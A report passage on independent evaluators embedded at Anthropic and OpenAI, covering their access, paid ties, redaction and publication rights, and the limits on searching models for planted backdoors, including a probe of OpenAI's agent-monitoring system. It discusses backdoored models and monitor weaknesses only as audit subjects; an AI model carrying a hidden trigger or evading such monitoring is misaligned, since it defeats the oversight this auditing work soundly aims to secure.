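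| SecureBio | Narrow, early-stage access | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report |

Anthropic's other embedded evaluator is Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Its planned work includes checking whether models behave as intended. That could cover backdoors, but they don't appear in the published description. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had opposed this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

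Less is public about OpenAI. METR lists one project there since the September promise. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. The list runs to 5 November, and no title on it concerns planted backdoors. The reviews of misalignment at Anthropic are the closest to that topic.

The embedded METR team doesn't have access to the model's architecture, so it lacks full white-box access. The reported terms don't mention the weights. Methods such as trigger reconstruction require both, so the team can't run them independently, although Anthropic's staff could run them on its behalf.

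Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a separate assessment in which METR had access to some training information, but the public can't check much of that information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Reviewers' right to publish their findings has changed quickly. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to people familiar with the talks. OpenAI says it doesn't seek approval over the full text of reports. On 15 October, Anthropic said it couldn't veto the embedded METR team's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize in public without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio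 still needs approval to publish.

METR has published at least one conclusion that was uncomfortable for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic says it can't publish everything because some information could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to move faster. According to The Indian Express, both companies also worry that embedded evaluators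 could take secrets to a rival. The companies have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

These are good reasons not to publish training methods, but weaker reasons to bar an examiner from searching for a backdoor. The examiner could search the weights on the company's own machines, as visitors to source-code centres read code on the vendor's premises. They could then publish only their search methods and whether they found a trigger. As Dahlem and Vieira point out, everyone else must still trust the auditor if the audit is confidential. That is easier if the company doesn't choose the auditor, pay for the work or approve the report.
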